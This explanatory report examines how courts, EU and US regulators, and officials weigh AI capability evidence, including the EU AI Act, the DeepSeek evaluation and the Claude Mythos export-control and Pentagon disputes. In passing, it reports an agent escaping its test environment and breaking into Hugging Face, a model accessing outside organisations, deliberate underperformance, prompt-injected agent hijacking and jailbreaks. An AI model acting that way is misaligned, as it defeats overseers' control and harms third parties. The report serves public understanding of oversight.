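A hearsay rule would be simpler for judges, who could exclude a chatbot's opinion without studying its error rate, but it might also exclude tools with excellent test results. The existing hearsay rules contain an exception for statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and a party could try to meet it with benchmark scores. In those cases, judges would still have to decide what the scores prove.

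### What judges have in the meantime

Federal judges use the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for technical background. The Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research and education agency, publishes it with the National Academies. The fourth edition, released at the end of December 2025, is the first since 2011 and the first with a chapter on AI. The manual explains methods and the questions they raise, and leaves decisions about admitting evidence to the judge.

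In 2023, the Center had also published a primer on AI for federal judges by James Baker, Laurie Hobart and Matthew Mittelsteadt. It encourages judges to ask what a system was designed to do, what data it learned from, and how often it produces false positives and false negatives. A judge can put these questions to an expert today under Rule 702. If a party offers the output through a clerk instead of an expert, there may be nobody in the courtroom who can answer them.

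## Regulators write standards for capability tests

A judge mostly has to work with the test results that the parties bring to court, while a regulator can specify in advance how developers must run a test and what they must report. The European Union has gone furthest in setting such rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on the developers of the most capable models, so someone has to decide which models qualify.

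### When the EU treats a model as high-impact

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are used in products such as chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk serious enough to affect public health, safety or society across the EU. Under the Act's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators may establish with benchmarks or other methods. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in this class by its own decision.

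The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard is relative and rises with each generation of models, so a model that would have met it in 2023 might fall far short in 2026.

In practice, the Act relies mainly on computing power to identify models with high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This is a crude measure of ability, but a developer can calculate it before training ends, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions.

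A model's maker can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's top speed, and the average share of that speed the chips reach. Suppose an imaginary Model K trains for 60 days on 4,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 percent of it. The total is 4,000 × 5,184,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission allows an error of 30 percent in such estimates. If K's maker had underestimated by that much, the true total would be about 1.08 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

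Benchmarks have a smaller role than the wording of Article 51 of the EU AI Act suggests. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for benchmarks to supplement the computing threshold and says they should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. The European Commission can add them without new legislation. As of July 2026, the Act's text named no benchmark or qualifying score.

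A 2025 study for the Commission's research service, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed a way to fill this gap. It would apply a statistical method, principal components analysis, to many models' scores on varied benchmarks to find the weighted mix of scores that best captures the differences between models. Models could then be ranked on that mix, which suits the Act's relative definition. But Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of different abilities often rank models in much the same order, so a high rank may show that a model is generally strong without showing whether it is dangerous.

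When the Commission designates a model itself, it applies the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data, the computing power, the types of input and output, the number of users, and benchmarks and other evaluations. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, regardless of its evaluation scores.

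### Arguing that a model is weaker than it looks

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer may include arguments that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". According to Orrick, the model then counts as having systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions.

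According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, evidence for a rebuttal can include benchmark results and scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its performance. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the computing threshold. If the Commission designated a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons.

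Companies usually gain from high scores when advertising a model, but a company contesting its classification gains from low ones. Low scores are also much easier to produce. Martínez's experiments with GPT-4 showed that a different prompt alone can shift a score substantially. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model is weak only if the testers tried hard to get a high one.

### What the Code of Practice requires of a test

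The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them but gives little detail on how. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail in a chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates signatories' position when it describes them as enjoying a "presumption of conformity".

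Evaluations under the Code must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose a company tests whether its Model K can find security flaws in software, and K finds 20 out of 40, a score of 50 percent.

- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test itself. Suppose descriptions of 15 of the flaws were in K's training data, and K found 14 of those. It then found only 6 of the 25 flaws that were new to it, or 24 percent. The Code's suggested safeguards include keeping test data out of training, using large enough samples and having graders work blind.
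- **External validity** means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Suppose all 40 flaws are new to K, but the testers show it the page of code that contains each one. A real attacker would have to search millions of lines, so the 50 percent could be accurate and still exaggerate the danger.
- **Reproducibility** means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Suppose the testers give K several attempts at each flaw, count the best one, and keep no record of the prompts or the number of attempts. A second team gets 30 percent and nobody can work out why.

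RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) had collected practices that might promote the same three qualities, drawing on fields such as psychology and biology. Several of the tests behind earlier capability claims would have failed the Code's standard. The MIT classroom exercise kept no detailed records, so nobody could reproduce it. At first, the lawyers who graded GPT-4's bar exam essays knew that a machine had written them, which is a weakness in internal validity.

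The Code also requires developers to work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the attackers they worry about would, and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Testers need suitable expertise, and under the Code at least 20 working days of testing is appropriate for most risks. Outside evaluators who do not depend financially on the developer must normally test the model too. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified may proceed without them if it allows for the added uncertainty.

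Developers then send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on each model. The report must describe how they ran and scored the tests and, where a comparison with people exists, how the scores compare. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can see what a score looks like. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only when it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The regulator should therefore receive the test conditions, but a journalist or a lawyer may have only the headline result.

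### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

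The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties to evaluate those models. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) dates the requests to September 1, but that was evidently the day the Commission confirmed them. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty developers and covered the safety of the most advanced models, as well as copyright and transparency.

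Two further requests followed security incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had questioned both companies after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying the questions covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

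Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. One difficulty may be that most of a developer's duties begin when it puts a model on the EU market, but these incidents happened during testing. Orrick had noted a year earlier that the Commission's guidelines barely explain what developers must do before release.

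*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying on September 11 that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. But by early December the Commission had apparently not fined a developer or recalled a model under these rules. It also still relies on the companies for a good deal of its information. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

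### What California and New York make developers publish

The two main US state laws, which legislators passed partly because of the tests discussed above, leave the choice of testing method to the developer. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and neither lets a developer rebut the classification by showing that a model is weak. The heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

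| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety plan | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Similar |
| Report with each new model | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played | Similar |
| Serious safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
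| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The published plan must explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. California defines this roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. But SB 53 does not require the tests behind that decision to be valid or reproducible. A developer complies if it carries out the testing it promised, however modest, and violates the law if it does less than it promised. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish.

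SB 53 also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This rule is weaker than the one in advertising law because a developer does not need evidence before it speaks, but it also covers statements outside advertising, such as those in a safety report or an interview. A company that exaggerated how dangerous its model was might also break the law, because the wording is not limited to statements that play down the risk. No court appears to have ruled on that question.

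### US federal guidance and the evidence in public comments

The federal government has relied on voluntary guidance. In January 2026 NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, on running automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers deciding what to measure and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It does not cover uplift studies. Under the draft, evaluators should report their uncertainty and keep their claims within what the test supports. Although the guidance isn't binding, a lawyer could use it in court to argue that an expert's benchmark fell short of accepted practice.

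NIST invited comments on the draft, and the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability separately from their accuracy submitted some. Federal agencies must consider public comments before they issue binding rules, and they often ask for comments on guidance too. Comments give outsiders a formal way to present test results to regulators.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence cited in public comments to regulators. They collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies, and kept only those that had led to some government response. From 13,698 comments they removed mass-campaign letters and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand.

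Businesses wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other type of commenter, but universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which cited websites more than any other type of source. Trade associations cited legal sources at roughly three times the rate of the businesses they often represent.

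About 42 percent of the citations to research (1,867 of 4,451) were to preprints, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 43.5 percent later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Regulators probably can't avoid preprints in a field that moves this fast. The paper by Katz and colleagues on GPT-4's bar exam and Martínez's correction both circulated first as preprints.

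More than half of the commenters whose self-citations Tran and colleagues analysed cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 were a mix of civil society groups, companies, universities and trade associations. Universities wrote 40 percent of the research they cited and businesses 16 percent, although Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses cite their own research most often. Businesses stood out for citing their own preprints, which made up 64 percent of their self-citations.

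The study weakens the idea that AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in written comments. But it counts sources without assessing their quality, and an agency could receive ten citations to one weak benchmark and only one to a careful trial. Its "website" category would include both a company's technical report and a news story, and the researchers left out documents attached to comments. They also could not tell whether the evidence changed any decision.

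### The government's test of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department renamed from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, is responsible for NIST's work on testing AI models. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with Communist Party talking points. On September 30, CAISI published its evaluation of models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had alarmed American investors that January.

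CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. These were its main findings:

- The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
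- One DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards. The American models complied with 8 percent.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives.

After CAISI tested DeepSeek's models, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek was the only foreign company whose models CAISI had tested, so it had no evidence about French or Canadian ones, and it had compared them with only four American models from two companies. The results support the narrower claim that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best American ones on these tests and much easier to misuse.

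Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the evaluation a political attack presented as science. He objected that CAISI had found no hidden spyware or back doors, and that people who run DeepSeek's models on their own computers send no data to China. Both points are fair, but neither rebuts the results on hijacking and malicious requests, which apply wherever someone runs the model. The American models in CAISI's comparison also included one that was free to download, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

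The test of political narratives is easier to criticise because CAISI chose narratives associated with one government. The test could show that DeepSeek's models favoured China, but not whether American models favoured the United States. Such a test may be reasonable for a government worried about foreign propaganda, but it does not measure political bias in general.

The finding on cost was also soon out of date. The day before the evaluation appeared, DeepSeek released a new model, V3.2-Exp, and cut its prices by more than half. Suppose a set of tasks had cost $100 with DeepSeek and $65 with the American model. If DeepSeek's price halved and its new model needed the same amount of computing, the tasks would cost $50 with DeepSeek, and the American model would go from 35 percent cheaper to 30 percent more expensive.

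### Can benchmarks carry this much weight?

A regulator that relies on benchmarks inherits their flaws. *Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review that found many benchmarks without a settled definition or any reported validation, relied on 29 expert reviewers. They found that only 16 percent of the articles used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, although the EU's Code lists statistical significance among the ways to show internal validity. About 27 percent used convenience sampling, which means taking questions that were easy to get, such as those from existing exams. The reviewers gave the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles large numbers.

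Researchers built most of these benchmarks to compare methods, and a rough test can be good enough for that. The review suggests that a regulator can't assume a published benchmark meets the Code's standard, though it doesn't show that benchmark scores are worthless.

The Code relies on benchmark scores in one of its exemptions. A developer may skip outside evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the full process. One condition is that the new model's scores on suitable lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the earlier model's, within a negligible margin of error. A new model could meet that condition and still differ widely from the earlier one on work that no benchmark covers. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring that the developer foresee no materially different danger and know of no other difference that would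 increase the risk. But the developer seeking the exemption makes both judgments, at least initially.

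## Claude Mythos, export controls and the Pentagon dispute in 2026

U.S. federal officials acted on a capability claim within 66 days, without publishing any tests or a standard, whereas the EU took years to write rules for testing powerful models. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. On June 12, the Commerce Department restricted two successors to the model, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts over a different kind of claim, that Anthropic's control over its own models made it a danger to the military.

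### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic published two accounts of Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave security researchers the test conditions and results. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) told the public about a programme that lent the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft so they could repair their software before other people had similar tools. Both made claims about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use, and to write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws.

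Anthropic's clearest evidence concerned the model's ability to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview flaws in the Firefox browser that had already been fixed in a newer version, and asked for working exploits against the old one. It succeeded 181 times, while the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A footnote adds that the target was a test copy without some of the browser's usual protections, so the result does not mean 181 ways to attack someone using Firefox. The researchers also ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst damage they could do on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten targets.

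Existing tests of vulnerability finding had become too easy, and a model can pass them by remembering published flaws. The team therefore had Mythos Preview look for flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorised. Outsiders could not rule out memorisation in GPT-4's bar exam result. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The team also concentrated on flaws that make a program crash, which let ordinary software confirm that a report was real.

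### Where "thousands" came from

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified thousands more flaws of high or critical severity but could not be certain of the severity. Outside contractors who checked 198 of the model's reports by hand agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases and came within one level in 98 percent. The figure of "thousands" is based on the assumption that the remaining reports are equally accurate.

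If the 198 reports were a random sample, the true rate of exact agreement would be between about 85 and 93 percent. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings for human review, so the rate could differ for the rest. The agreement would also mean less if the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own.

In the public announcement, Anthropic left out these qualifications and wrote that the model "has already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". It also claimed that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. The security benchmark it cited, CyberGym, compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, not with people. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the scores as 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview and 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6.

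GPT-4's percentile appeared in its technical report, but the count of flaws was apparently missing from Mythos Preview's 244-page system card, according to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile review on a security blog.

Others shortened the claim further. The Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that the model "autonomously identified and exploited" unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues had written that it could do this "when directed by a user to do so". The difference is small, because the user had to do little more than ask, but readers of the shorter version may picture a system that starts attacks by itself.

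Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99 percent of the flaws had no fix yet, so publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes, or digital fingerprints, of documents and promised to release the documents within 135 days of notifying the affected software's maintainers. A hash can later prove that the company already held a particular file, though Carlini and colleagues conceded that the file could be empty. One sceptic, quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, objected that nobody else could evaluate the model and that people's role in the tests was unclear. The technical account does describe the prompts and what people did, but nearly everyone outside the company lacked access to the model at the time.

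### The UK tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos Preview and reported its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises that require breaking into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete such exercises before April 2025.

AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. These results show that Mythos Preview can do the task, but ten attempts are too few to tell how often it would succeed. The true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

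The simulation had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably execute" attacks on hardened networks, which AISI had not tested. This correction of an exaggerated claim went too far the other way, as had happened with the bar exam.

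A newer version soon did better. It completed the company simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and another simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (ARY News, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

### Epoch AI's review

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scores came from the developers' own documents, so the review was not wholly independent of them.

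Epoch AI also explained why some commentators had found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5. These commentators were often citing tests of an early version of the model, but Anthropic had given its partners a much stronger version in April. People had applied one version's results to another with the same name, this time to the developer's disadvantage.

Epoch AI could not establish how large the practical gain in finding flaws was, because every public benchmark was either too easy or measured something else. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a search with that much funding would probably have found many flaws with an older model too.

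Curl, software that moves data between computers, was a harder test because it was already heavily audited and its maintainers had used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat the earlier tools. Several partners, however, reported few false alarms. The model can also write an exploit to check a suspected flaw, which saves people time in sorting real flaws from false ones.

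Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos's cyber abilities were not just hype. The commentator Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, gave even odds that people had overstated them. Anthropic's most quoted number, the thousands of flaws, measures the model's ability to find flaws, and Epoch AI found the gain in that ability unclear. Anthropic's own researchers, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), wrote in May in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their main concern was the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks.

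### A classified benchmark

In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk requiring urgent action. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it.

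The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. S&P Global (2026) described this as access before public release, which may come later because partners often get a model first. The order states that it imposes no licensing requirement, and it creates no right enforceable in court.

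Keeping the benchmark classified prevents developers from training models on its questions and avoids publishing hacking tasks that might help attackers. But outsiders cannot check whether it measures the danger it is supposed to measure, and even developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate". Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the developer runs the tests and so knows how its model scored.

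### The letter of June 12

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released Mythos 5 along with Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards against hacking requests. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

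Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs an export licence. The department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter, and lawyers had to guess at its legal basis until Bloomberg obtained a copy four days later.

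News organisations disagreed about whether Lutnick had given a reason. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Dawn, carrying a Reuters report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Both accounts are defensible, because Lutnick named a danger without giving facts to support it. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

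Other people supplied possible reasons:

- In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the method turned up a few minor flaws that people already knew about.
- An unnamed official told Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had responded badly to the problem.
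- Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributed the decision to a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, and objected that officials had used no formal test or agreed threshold.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that assessment happened elsewhere in the department and mentioned CAISI, the centre that had tested DeepSeek's models.

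CAISI had published its DeepSeek results benchmark by benchmark, so critics could dispute each one, which nobody could do with Kessler's evaluation. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a report carried by teiss, that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. If so, officials changed their minds within three days, and the public never learned what new evidence they had.

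Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak added no risk, because other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without one. More than 80 security executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government could have answered that a small hole in the safeguards matters because of what else might get through. Anthropic had already addressed that worry by saying that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers could have investigated whether a narrow jailbreak makes a broad one more likely.

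Anthropic's own publicity also partly worked against it. Mayer Brown noted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government's fear "a factual basis in public record", and much of that record began with Anthropic's April announcement. But that announcement described a model without public safeguards, whereas Fable 5 had them.

### Who could contest the evidence

A company can normally ask a court to review a federal agency's factual findings under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from that review. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but a court cannot overturn the decision just because the evidence for it is weak.

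One customer, a litigation-technology company called Legion LegalTech with employees in Canada, sued anyway on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued Lutnick's directive exceeded the export statute. Users of Fable 5 send questions and receive answers but never obtain the model itself, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The government could reply that foreign developers collect a model's answers to train copies of it, a practice called distillation. A judge could decide that dispute without hearing evidence about how dangerous the models were.

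Anthropic might have had a constitutional argument for seeing the evidence. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site, and a federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. *Ralls* concerned property that the government had forced a company to give up, so a court might not have extended the ruling to a temporary limit on who can use a product.

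On June 18, four members of Congress, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the evidentiary threshold, the technical evaluations and the names of the people who had prepared them. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They wanted answers by June 26, though Congress could not compel a quick reply.

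On that day, Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" in talks and "appropriate safeguards", and reserved the right to change the terms (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). He did not elaborate on what Anthropic had promised (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. The withdrawal probably left little for Legion's judge to decide, and the legal theory behind the letter remains untested.

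OpenAI went through a similar process without receiving a letter. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to start that way. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Because the government had only made a request, OpenAI had no decision to challenge, and officials did not have to justify a finding.

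The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. Kessler's testimony supports this. He told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they do not follow the order's pathway. In the administration's defence, private letters are faster than formal rules, which can take more than a year, and the administration lifted this letter after 18 days. Some evidence about foreign intelligence services must also stay secret, but that doesn't explain why the general standard is secret too.

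Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. *The Many Open Questions* (Adam Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that it was still not public, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Anthropic says it wants a transparent process set by statute, and it has circulated its own draft bill in Congress.

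### What a developer can do to a deployed model

The Pentagon dispute began before Mythos. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, started using Claude in 2024. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic was the first American AI developer to receive such a designation.

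The government argued that Anthropic could influence its models after the military had come to depend on them. Benchmark scores are irrelevant to this claim, because Anthropic's control over a model depends on how the customer runs it.

Suppose a county uses Model K, the imaginary model that took the electricians' exam, to check building permits. If K runs on its maker's computers, the maker can alter it or turn it off at any time. If the county runs a copy on its own computers and installs the maker's updates, the maker can change K only through an update, which the county could test first. If the county runs a disconnected copy and never updates it, the maker can no longer alter it or turn it off, but any hidden behaviour from training would remain, and the county might not be able to find it. An expert could tell which arrangement applies by checking who has administrative access and who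 approves updates.

The events of June 12 showed that Anthropic can turn off models on commercial services for users worldwide at short notice, but not that it could turn off a copy on a closed military network.

Almost any company that supplies software needing updates can interfere with it to some degree. If that ability alone made a company a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could designate most of its software suppliers. It needed a reason to think Anthropic was more likely than other suppliers to interfere, and the obvious candidate was the company's insistence on limiting how the military used Claude. But Anthropic said the government had punished it for that same insistence and for defending it publicly.

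### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in different courts, according to its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). The company added that the written determination behind one designation was dated March 3 but did not reach it until March 19.

| | Federal trial court, Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
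|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on procurement by federal agencies |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Route | An ordinary lawsuit before one judge | A petition straight to three appeals judges |
| Review of the evidence | Whether the agency explained its decision rationally on the record it had | Also whether the record, or classified material given to the court, offers substantial support |
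| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused to suspend it on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |

In California, the government weakened its own case by narrowing the designation. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that Justice Department lawyers told the court contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department. The lawyers also said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, though the department could still forbid this by other means. If officials seriously feared that Anthropic would sabotage military systems through Claude, that is one of the first uses they would have wanted the designation to stop.

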